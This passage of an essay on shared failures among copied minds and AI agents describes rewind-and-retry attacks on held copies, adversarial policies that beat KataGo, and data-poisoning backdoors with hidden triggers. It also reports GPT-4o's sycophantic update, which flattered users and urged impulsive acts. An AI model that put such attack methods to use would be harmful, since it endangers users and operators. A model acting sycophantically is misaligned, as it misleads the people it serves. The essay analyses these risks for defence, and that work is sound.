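The other common mistake is to assume that the correlation measured on everyday work also holds in a disaster. In the running example, the copies' troubles are independent in every year without a shared failure. An operator with 50 years of records has a 78% chance of never having seen a shared failure. An operator who hasn't seen one would estimate the correlation at zero instead of 0.33, and the effective number at a billion instead of three.

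Even when measured correctly, the correlations between pairs of minds do not determine how often all of them fail at once. Three minds that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, might never all be wrong together, or might all be wrong together a quarter of the time. Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures the gap. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number of cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. *NatPar* (2026) shows the same problem in weather insurance, where two collections of frost contracts can have the same correlation but very different chances of a joint catastrophe.

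An attacker makes the figure measured on ordinary tasks even less relevant, because those tasks sample the situations that copies usually meet, while an attacker looks for the one they handle worst. Nagaraj and Lee write that in an intentional attack, the attacker chooses quantities that nature would otherwise have set. Copies could make nearly uncorrelated errors in their daily work and still all obey the same strange sentence from an attacker. Errors can also be perfectly correlated but hardly matter, as when all the copies misspell the same word.

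*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that standard security tests cannot distinguish a group of models with shared vulnerabilities from a diverse one. Some tests attack each model separately and others try a single input on all of them, but a real attacker might use a few inputs that together defeat most of the group.

For copies of one template, a more useful figure is the largest share of the population that any one input can disable. Testers can estimate it by searching for harmful inputs on some copies, then trying the best ones, unchanged, on other copies with different histories and tasks. If one message disables 90 of 100 such copies, the operator should plan for losing most of the population to it, even if the everyday correlation is low. If the testers find nothing, the true figure may still be high, because an attacker who searches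 for longer could find an input they missed.

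## Attacks that work on every copy

An attacker who holds a copy of a digital mind can save its state, try to manipulate it, watch the response, then restore the saved state and try again on a mind that doesn't remember the earlier attempt. The attacker can then use whatever works on all the other copies. By contrast, someone who wants to manipulate a particular person gets few chances, because a clumsy attempt makes the target wary and the target may warn other people.

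### The arithmetic of rewinding

Suppose one approach in a million would get the copy to do what the attacker wants, and the attacker picks approaches at random. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, so after about three million tries the attacker has a 95% chance of having found an approach that works. The same attacker would have a three in a million chance against a human who breaks off contact after three attempts.

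If each try takes ten minutes of the copy's time, three million tries would take about 57 years of running time, which a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in only three weeks. If em wages are at least as high as the cost of the hardware, as Hanson expects, the computing would cost no more than about 57 annual em salaries, and the result might work on a billion minds. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about AI agents built on one model. When the attacker's prize grows with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not, adding agents makes the shared model a more attractive target.

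Rewinding lets an attacker search faster than random guessing would. The attacker can repeat a conversation with one sentence changed to see whether that sentence mattered. They can also repeat a successful approach on a few hundred restored copies to find out whether it worked only because of a passing mood or some randomness in the copy's replies.

An attacker without a copy could still make three million tries by contacting a million working copies three times each. But the copies might report the odd conversations, and an operator who pools the reports could see the pattern. An attacker who has a copy can search for a working attack on their own machines, so the operator may learn of the search only when the finished attack arrives.

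### Stealing a mind

Attackers can sometimes get a copy of a mind without stealing it. Companies publish the weights of some AI models for anyone to download, and Hanson expects some ems to let anyone copy and run them. He thinks most ems will fear mind theft, because a thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy, learn its secrets, or wipe out the value of investments made in it. He also says there will be many ways to prevent it.

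Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning em slaves. Low wages should also discourage thieves who only want free labor, since hiring an em would cost little more than running a stolen one. But they would not reduce a stolen copy's value for practicing attacks that work on the other copies. That value depends on how many other copies are at work and what they guard, so the most widely used templates would be the most worth stealing. Archive copies make recovery easier, but they also give a thief more places to find the one copy needed.

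Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders prevail in computer security, which includes how easy such thefts would be. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers' processing time, but expect it to destabilize relations between states if that time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. Slower processors would also make a search of three million tries take longer.

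Eckersley and Sandberg think that open emulation technology would be safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean toward the first view and tentatively recommend open research and free software.

This recommendation does not easily apply to templates. When a developer publishes the code that runs emulations, outsiders can find and fix its faults. They can also find faults in a published template, but those are harder to fix, and publishing the template gives every attacker a copy to practice on. Good computer security protects only against theft, and does not stop someone from talking a working copy into a mistake.

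### How a weak player beats superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides a well-measured example of using a copy of a system to search for its flaws. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program against a frozen copy of it. The attacking program could query KataGo's neural network on any position and get its output, but could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning ahead.

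The first attacker exploited the scoring rules used in computer Go by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

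The researchers repeated the search against the patched program and found an attack that was harder to fix. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting KataGo.

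Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These low rates overstate how much protection an operator would get from switching to a different template, because the attacking program kept planning as if its opponent were KataGo. The idea behind the attack transferred well once a person adapted it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. The same expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running. Other people have since beaten several more leading programs this way.

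Head starts show how large the flaw is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Wang's colleague had given the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won. The champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs at nine stones by playing in a deliberately confused way, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is consistent with the colleague's win, though it was not a test.

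### How the Go defenses fared

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended version of KataGo, until it won 47% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They trained new attackers against each defended program. The table also includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

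| Defense | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Same program, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program and attacker as the row above | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on more attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
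| Same program, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply, but attackers still beat every one. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring trick that look nearly the same to a human. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing spent on the program it beat. The programs seem to have learned each variant separately, whereas a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid the trick in general.

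Tseng and colleagues also found that any one fixed attack is easy to block, so results against old attacks are easily overrated. *ResTNet* (2024), for instance, reports that a network combining two designs greatly reduced the original ring attack's success rate from 70%, but an attacker with access to the new network can train against it. The vision transformer's failure also suggests that changing the architecture may not produce independent templates. The researchers suspect that the weakness comes from training a program by having it play against itself, which is how their new program learned too.

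### Planting a flaw before the copying starts

An attacker who can put a flaw into a template does not need to search for one. AI developers train their models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone publishes text designed to teach future models a hidden response to some trigger. Every copy of a poisoned model starts with the flaw, and the attacker already knows what triggers it.

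Poisoning a model's training data takes surprisingly little text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The researchers also poisoned a later stage of training so that a trigger would stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

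The text still has to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often public comments on web pages would get in. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled carried comments, 72% of the comments they inserted survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the developers' filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of pages. Though small, that share amounts to more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to one large training collection.

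Whether the flaw survives later training is less clear. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, then gave the models ordinary training in following instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about eleven times larger kept under 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a hidden harmful action planted in models trained to operate a computer. When the trigger was something that could occur naturally in the model's work, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. When an attacker had to insert the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% even for the largest.

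The two results may be compatible. Ordinary training gives a model plenty of practice in comparing things fairly, which could weaken a planted preference, but it may never affect a response to one specific trigger. The stage of training also matters, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes as training proceeds. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the two trends may not hold at that scale.

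A planted flaw can easily pass unnoticed. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study of 250 documents, argues that poisoning still somewhat favors defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This is a good argument for inspecting the data but a weaker one for testing the model by trial and error. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and three million tries would almost certainly miss it.

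An emulation's developer would face a similar risk from insiders. Someone who tampered with the scan, or with the mind's training before it was copied, could plant a habit in every worker copied from that mind.

### Software exploits and manipulation

A software exploit makes a computer do something that its code should have prevented. It works regardless of what the mind on that computer believes, so differences in memory or mood give the copies no protection. Other templates that run on the same software are equally exposed.

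Manipulation works through the mind's own judgment, including its fears, loyalties and habits of inference. It may succeed with one copy and fail with another that knows more or is in a better mood. It is also harder to fix. The two Go attacks differ in roughly the same way, since a simple rule completely stopped the passing trick, but KataGo still misjudged rings after repeated retraining.

Most attempts to bypass language models' safeguards resemble manipulation, because they exploit how a model interprets what it reads. Such an input will have about the same chance of working on every copy with the same weights and context. Nagaraj and Lee similarly distinguish technical compromise from persuasion, a distinction that also matters once compromised agents start to influence others.

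The closest evidence that an attacker could fit a manipulation to one particular template again comes from Go. Wang and colleagues tested their attackers on versions of KataGo from different stages of its training. The attack that beat the final version also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through, but not on a much earlier one. The researchers concluded that different versions have "unique vulnerabilities". The difference in success rates, 97% against KataGo and 6% or less against other programs, suggests the same. But a Go program has no fears or loyalties, and the attackers didn't have to persuade it of anything. The equivalent experiment can't be done on a human mind, because nobody can return a person to an earlier mental state.

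The claim that a patient attacker could find words that would break any given em is therefore an extrapolation, but it seems fairly safe, at least for failures short of a complete breakdown. Relatives and swindlers often find a person's particular weak points through ordinary contact, with far fewer than three million tries and no way to undo a mistake.

### How many copies would fall

An attack developed on a held copy is unlikely to work on every other copy, because their memories and contexts differ. A threat against some project means nothing to a copy that has never heard of it. Hanson suggests another obstacle. He expects ems to agree to occasional tests in simulations they cannot tell from reality, so an em in a strange situation will suspect a test and be especially loyal. If he is right, a bizarre approach from a stranger might make many copies behave more loyally.

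An attacker's copy can also go out of date. The attacks that Wang and colleagues developed against an early version of KataGo did not work well on later versions. An em archive stolen five years ago might likewise be a poor guide to copies that have kept learning since. This protects AI models less, because their weights usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

An attack can be disastrous even if it works on only some of the copies. In the running example, disabling 30% of them for a year would mean losing 300 million copy-years, thirty times the loss in an ordinary year. The share that would fail could be very uncertain even for a known flaw, as the figures from Hu and colleagues show. They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any run failed, so their 93% success rate is consistent with anything from 3% to 93% of single runs failing.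 If a billion copies each met a trigger like this once, between 30 million and 930 million could fail, and the number would rise if the copies kept meeting it.

An attacker can also increase the share of copies that an attack works on. After finding an attack that works, they can test it on copies they hold, giving those copies many different invented histories, and adjust it until it works on most of them. Hidden differences between the copies would make these tests less reliable.

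The operator can run the same search first, and has the advantage of knowing the copies' real histories. Suppose the template has a thousand separate flaws, and each try has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given one. An attacker would then need only about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the operator first makes three million tries and repairs every flaw it finds, about 50 flaws will remain, and the attacker will need about 60,000 tries. The operator would need about ten million tries for a 95% chance of finding all thousand.

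This calculation assumes that each repair works and creates no new flaw. The Go experiments suggest that repairs would be narrower, since programs trained against one form of the ring trick kept losing to the next. Over the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. An operator with a billion copies to protect can probably supply that much computing more easily than most attackers can, but an attacker succeeds if the operator fails to stop even one serious attack.

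Searching for attacks that work on every copy of an emulation would also mean subjecting copies to millions of attempts to deceive, frighten or break them. Ems who accept an occasional loyalty test might refuse this. An operator who respected their refusal would have to search less extensively than an attacker who did not ask for consent.

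## Breakdowns that need no attacker

A population of copies can also break down together without anyone trying to harm it. Copies started from one saved state may reach a limit at the same age, or an operator may make one harmful change to all of them. A single event may distress every copy, and new circumstances may bring out a disposition that the original never had reason to show. Nobody has run a human emulation, so the evidence comes from machines, AI models and identical twins.

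### Limits that arrive at the same age

The Boeing 787 airliner has four main generators, each with its own control unit. A software counter in each unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into failsafe mode. If all four units had been started at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together and the plane would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration order in the Federal Register (2015). Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests. The 248-day figure probably comes from a signed 32-bit counter that advances every hundredth of a second, since such a counter overflows after 248.6 days. Having four generators did not protect against this failure, because the fault depended only on how long each unit had been continuously powered.

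An emulation's software could contain a counter like that. The mind itself might also wear out, though more gradually. Hanson expects most ems to work near their most productive age, often 50 or more, and in the larger labor markets he expects whole teams to start and retire together. Their operator should see the decline coming, since an em can learn what its later life will be like by watching older copies in the same job. But the operator may have less time to prepare than it seems, because Hanson thinks ems will typically run at a thousand times human speed, and at that speed three subjective centuries pass in under four months.

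Staggered starts help even if nobody knows where the limit is. Suppose each of a billion copies has a fault like the 787's. If the operator started them all on the same morning, they all fail on the same day. If the operator started them evenly over 248 days, about four million fail each day, and the operator can begin restarting the rest after the first day of failures.

### One change to every copy

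Shulman imagines experimenters altering an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. A few would raise its output, and the experimenters would copy those versions and delete the others. This removes alterations that do harm quickly, but misses any whose harm appears only after the trial ends.

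Invented numbers can illustrate his warning that competition could make a risky alteration universal. If an alteration raises output by 10% but brings a 1% chance each year that the whole clan goes insane, a clan that accepts it produces about 9% more in the first year on average. Over 50 years, the clan has about a 40% chance of going insane. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a clan that refuses the alteration may go out of business long before the clans that accepted it go insane. Shulman also thinks that some alterations would work on unrelated emulations. If so, a population with many templates could still share one flaw, because every clan bought the same improvement. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of changes will be useful, since brains are complex and poorly understood. That would mean fewer dangerous alterations, but also more clans using the same ones.

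There is a more general argument that altered minds will be fragile. Brains cope with injury and aging partly because they have spare capacity and can reorganize, but evolution could favor this resilience only against disturbances that animals met. Software allows very different ones, such as changing the output of a simulated gland or strengthening one type of connection throughout the brain, and some parts of the mind may have no defense against them. The effects of psychoactive drugs make this plausible. On the other hand, people usually wake from general anesthesia as themselves, although humans did not evolve to survive it. So a brain may withstand some new disturbances by luck, but an operator can infer little about which ones from its past resilience.

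### Two faults that reached ChatGPT's users

Updating an AI model is the closest present equivalent to altering every copy. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a new version, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on the number exposed, since some of them will not have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it.

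The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

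OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether people like the answers is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

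A later fault took months to become obvious. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check of the model's verbal habits, according to Techedt's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026). Mentions of goblins had risen by 175%. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI was apparently not very concerned until March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 and some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation".

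OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to an optional "Nerdy" personality. In training the model for it, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as others did. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI shut the personality off in March, but the next model, GPT-5.5, still tended to mention goblins in early tests of OpenAI's coding tool.

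ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users before the goblins appeared, so many people may have seen one. The goblins did no obvious harm, and neither episode depends on whether the models feel anything. But a more harmful fault could spread the same way, from a reward intended for one setting into other settings and then into later models. Someone who inspects copies one at a time could also miss it. A single goblin looks like a choice of words, and the habit shows up only when someone counts across many conversations.

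### Shared grief and unfamiliar circumstances

Copies of a person share that person's attachments. If the original had a daughter, a billion copies would remember raising her, and they would all lose her on the same day. Among humans, a private death usually devastates only a few people, and even a public disaster affects people with very different histories.

Twin studies suggest that people who start out alike tend to react alike to terrible events. *A twin study of genetic and environmental contributions to liability* (1993) examined 4,042 pairs of male twins who had served in the US military during the Vietnam era. It found that genes substantially influenced how susceptible the men were to each of the 15 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder studied, such as reliving the event or avoiding reminders of it.

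In *A Twin Study of the Effects of the Vietnam War on Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Goldberg, True and colleagues (1990) studied 715 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had served in Southeast Asia. In 1987, 16.8% of the twins who had served there had the disorder, compared with 5.0% of their brothers. If service there accounts for the whole difference, about 70% of the cases among the men who went would not have occurred had they stayed away, and those men's vulnerability would have remained hidden, perhaps for life.

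The person who becomes a template is much like the brother who stayed away. A clean medical history covers only what that person lived through, and they will not have worked beside a thousand versions of themselves or known that most of them would end at the close of the day. Shulman's staged situations could expose some of these weaknesses if the testers think of the right ones. The same figures are also somewhat reassuring, since more than 80% of the men who served in Southeast Asia did not have the disorder in 1987.

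### How often identical twins share an illness

Twin studies of schizophrenia give a better measure of how often the same start leads to the same breakdown. *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2018) used Danish national registers covering 31,524 pairs of twins born between 1951 and 2000. If one identical twin had schizophrenia, the chance that the other had it too was 33%. For fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people, it was 7%. *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* (2026), by Cardno, Marshall and colleagues, reports similar rates for the combination of delusions and hallucinations, 38% to 41% for identical twins and about 6% for fraternal twins.

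The Danish study also estimates the heritability of schizophrenia at 79%, although the concordance is only 33%. The two figures are compatible because the heritability refers to an underlying liability that varies smoothly from person to person. In the statistical model, people become ill when their liability passes a threshold, so twins with nearly the same liability can fall on different sides of the threshold.

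Schizophrenia affects about 1% of people, so a concordance of 33% between identical twins implies a correlation of about 0.32. If copies resembled each other exactly as much as identical twins do, a billion of them would count as about three independent minds by the formula for the effective number. If a randomly chosen copy had the illness, its operator should expect about a third of the others to develop it at some point in their lives.

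They would not all do so at once. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia* (Zhan, Sham and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of identical twins who both became ill, whose ages at onset had an average correlation of 0.68. This may be a little too high, because a family that has seen one twin fall ill will probably notice the signs sooner in the other. A correlation of 0.68 would make the typical gap between twins a little over half the gap between unrelated patients. If unrelated patients typically differ by eleven years, twins differ by about six. A human health service could cope with an epidemic spread over six years, but ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through those years in just over two days of calendar time.

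### Why copies might be more alike than twins

Identical twins share their genes but start to differ before they are born. Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, explains that at least half of the variation in mental illness and related traits comes from influences that children in the same family do not share, although this half includes measurement error. Three decades of research into parenting and other outside events have accounted for only 1% or 2% of the variation. Plomin suggests that much of the rest may come from random noise in biological development, or from each person's private experience of events. Copies would share all of this up to the moment of copying, because the saved state includes the developed brain and its memories.

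Genetically identical animals can behave differently from their first day of life. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) studied the Amazon molly, a fish whose offspring are clones. They put 26 of these fish into separate, identical tanks immediately after birth and photographed each one every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, consistent differences between individuals already accounted for about 65% of the variation in swimming speed. Neither the fish's size nor its mother explained these differences. If someone could copy a grown fish, including its nervous system, the copies would start without them.

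The differences between the fish grew over the ten weeks, and copies of a mind would presumably also become less alike as they took on different work and made different friends. This might happen more slowly than in young twins. As the fish got older, their behavior became a better guide to how they would behave several weeks later, so a mature mind may change less than a young one. Fish are weak evidence about copied minds, but this suggests that for recently started copies, the 33% from twins is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of how often they share a breakdown.

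It is not a forecast of schizophrenia itself. That illness usually begins before age 30, so a template saved from a healthy 50-year-old is past most of the risk.

### What frequent resetting can and cannot do

The constant replacement that Shulman proposed for keeping officials loyal might also prevent breakdowns caused by drift or wear. Hanson expects most em work to be done this way because it would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though it would give up the chance to learn from the work. The typical worker would be a copy that starts in the morning and ends or retires that same day, so it would never reach a limit that takes months to arrive.

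Airlines did something similar with the 787. The 2015 order required them to switch off each plane's electrical power at least every 120 days, which took an hour and cost about $85. This reset the counters to zero but left the flaw in place, so a plane that missed two resets in a row could still lose power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software that corrected the counter. An airline could stop the resets on a plane only once all six of its control units, the main four and two others, had that software.

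Resetting helps even less when the flaw is present from the start. Each new ChatGPT conversation starts from the same weights, so users who opened a new one during the sycophancy episode got the same sycophantic model. OpenAI found that the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In those cases, clearing the memory would have removed only the extra sycophancy.

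Resetting copies can multiply the number of breakdowns caused by distressing news. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of breaking down when it hears that the original's daughter has died. If a billion copies hear it once, about a million break down. If the operator restores them every night to a state saved before the death, they hear it for the first time every morning, and about 365 million breakdowns occur in a year. Each breakdown lasts only until the next reset, so the lost output may be no greater, but many more minds go through the experience. The operator would do better to save a new state from a copy that has heard the news and coped with it.

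Frequent resets also keep the copies nearly identical, which can make a shared failure more likely. In the running example, suppose resetting halves the ordinary loss, from 1% to 0.5% of a year's output, but raises the annual chance of a shared failure from 0.5% to 0.6%, because it undoes changes that would have made some copies immune to a trigger. The average annual loss falls from 1.5% to 1.1%, but the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of years rises from 51% to 60.5%.

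Choosing how often to reset is also harder for a mind than for an airliner. The FAA could set the interval at 120 days because Boeing had found that the limit was 248. An operator who resets every copy daily will never learn what happens to the template on day 248, and will be unprepared if the resets stop. Letting a few copies run longer than the others would reveal the limit before the rest reached it.

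## How uniform human minds already are

Humans share many flaws too, so it would be unfair to judge copied minds against a population in which every mind fails independently. Swindlers and advertisers rely on habits that many people share. If people were already nearly as uniform as copies, replacing a human workforce with copies would add little risk of shared failure.

### One floor plan in different materials

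In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argue that all humans have the same basic mental design. A complex ability such as vision needs many genes that work together, but each child inherits a random mixture of its parents' genes. Suppose an ability needed six genes, and 10% of people carried each one, independently of the others. Only one person in a million would carry all six, so natural selection would have almost no complete cases to favor. Complex abilities should therefore be either nearly universal or absent, and inherited differences should mostly be matters of degree. Stomachs, for example, vary in size and shape, but nearly everyone has one and it works on the same plan.

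Differences of degree can matter a lot to a manipulator. Nearly everyone can feel pity, but a begging letter that persuades one person to give away their savings may get nothing from their neighbor. Tooby and Cosmides also expect the same inherited design to produce different adults in different circumstances.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that parasites explain why people's genes and proteins vary so much despite their shared design. A species of germ can go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, adapting to that host's body. Once it has evolved past that host's defenses, it can also get past those of any genetically identical host, much as an attacker who holds one copy of a mind can practice on it and learn how to defeat the others. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new combination of proteins, so the germs have to start adapting again. Tooby and Cosmides compare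 people to three houses built from the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone, where termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two.

Copies of a mind share both its basic design and the materials it is built from. The theory also suggests that human variety protects better against disease than against deception, because lies work through habits of inference, which are part of the basic design all people share. How much protection variety still gives against deception depends on how evenly weaknesses are spread among people. Psychologists have measured this spread for decisions about money.

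### Biases found in every country but not in every person

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described several ways people's choices between gambles depart from the standard theory of rational choice. For example, people tend to care more about the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than between a 51% and a 52% chance. For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, researchers gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The pooled answers matched the original pattern on 16 of the 17, though most effects were smaller than in 1979.

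In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money at different dates, with the sums scaled to local incomes. Some people would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also take $550 in two years over $500 in one, although the wait for the extra $50 is a year in both cases. The researchers tested for this inconsistency and four others, and found all five in every country.

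However, none of the five inconsistencies affected most people. The most common, discounting future gains more heavily than future losses, appeared in 40% of participants. About 54% of participants showed at least one inconsistency, and only 2% showed four. The choices were hypothetical, so participants might have answered some questions differently with real money.

A bias can be statistically well supported and still affect few people. In one classic problem, people imagine that they are about to see a play and have lost either some cash or a ticket of the same value. In the replication in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 90% would buy a ticket after losing the cash, compared with 77% after losing a ticket. The two losses are equally large, so the gap is good evidence of a bias, but it could arise even if only 13% of people were susceptible.

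Suppose 40% of people consistently make a certain error. A majority vote among 101 people chosen at random would be right about 98% of the time. A vote among 101 copies of one person would be unanimous, and wrong if that person was one of the 40%. Voting also fails for humans when most of them make the same error, so humans are most like copies where a bias affects nearly everyone.

### How much societies differ

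Evidence that a bias is universal may also come from too narrow a sample. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) pointed out that behavioral scientists mostly study people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They argued that these people are often unusual, including in their sense of fairness, willingness to cooperate and visual perception.

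Henrich and colleagues' example from perception is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has arrowheads pointing inward. Cross-cultural research from the 1960s found the illusion strongest among Westerners and nearly absent among some foragers, such as the San of the Kalahari. Henrich and colleagues favor the explanation, also discussed in *Perception in Practice*, that people who grow up among buildings full of square corners acquire visual habits that produce the illusion.

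In 2025 the psychologists Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed this. They pointed out that other animals also respond to the illusion, that it works with curved lines, and that people, including those blind from birth, can experience it by touch. They also criticized the old cross-cultural data. The animal evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, although experience could still affect its strength. Some differences between societies may also arise because people understand the experimenter's task differently, rather than because they see or reason differently.

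If Amir and Firestone are right, the illusion is one of the better candidates for a flaw that nearly all humans share. It is also fairly harmless, since people know about it and can check with a ruler.

Most of the variety in how people make decisions about money is within countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in the inconsistencies that Ruggeri and colleagues measured. An employer could therefore hire everyone from one country and still keep nearly all of this variety, but would lose nearly all of it by running copies of one person.

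### A television program that put children in hospital

Human populations sometimes meet a single trigger at once. On December 16, 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue about 12 times a second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 children to hospital, many of them with seizures. About 4.6 million households were watching, so roughly one child was taken to hospital for every 6,700 households. Thousands more children reported milder symptoms, though news coverage may have prompted some of those reports. A few children fell ill later, when news programs replayed the scene. The series went off the air for four months, and Japanese broadcasters adopted limits on flashing images.

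The broadcast reached millions of brains within seconds, and nobody had time to warn the viewers. Casualties stayed low because few people are that sensitive to flashing light. If a copy of an affected child had been watching in each household, there could have been far more. Some copies might not have reacted, since the distance to the screen and the lighting in the room also matter. But even if only a third had reacted, about the rate at which identical twins share schizophrenia, there would have been 1.5 million casualties.

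If the viewers had all been copies of a typical child, probably none would have been harmed. Copying removes the mixture of sensitive and insensitive people that kept the Japanese toll small but above zero, though it does not make a flaw more likely in any given mind.

### Can one message persuade nearly everyone?

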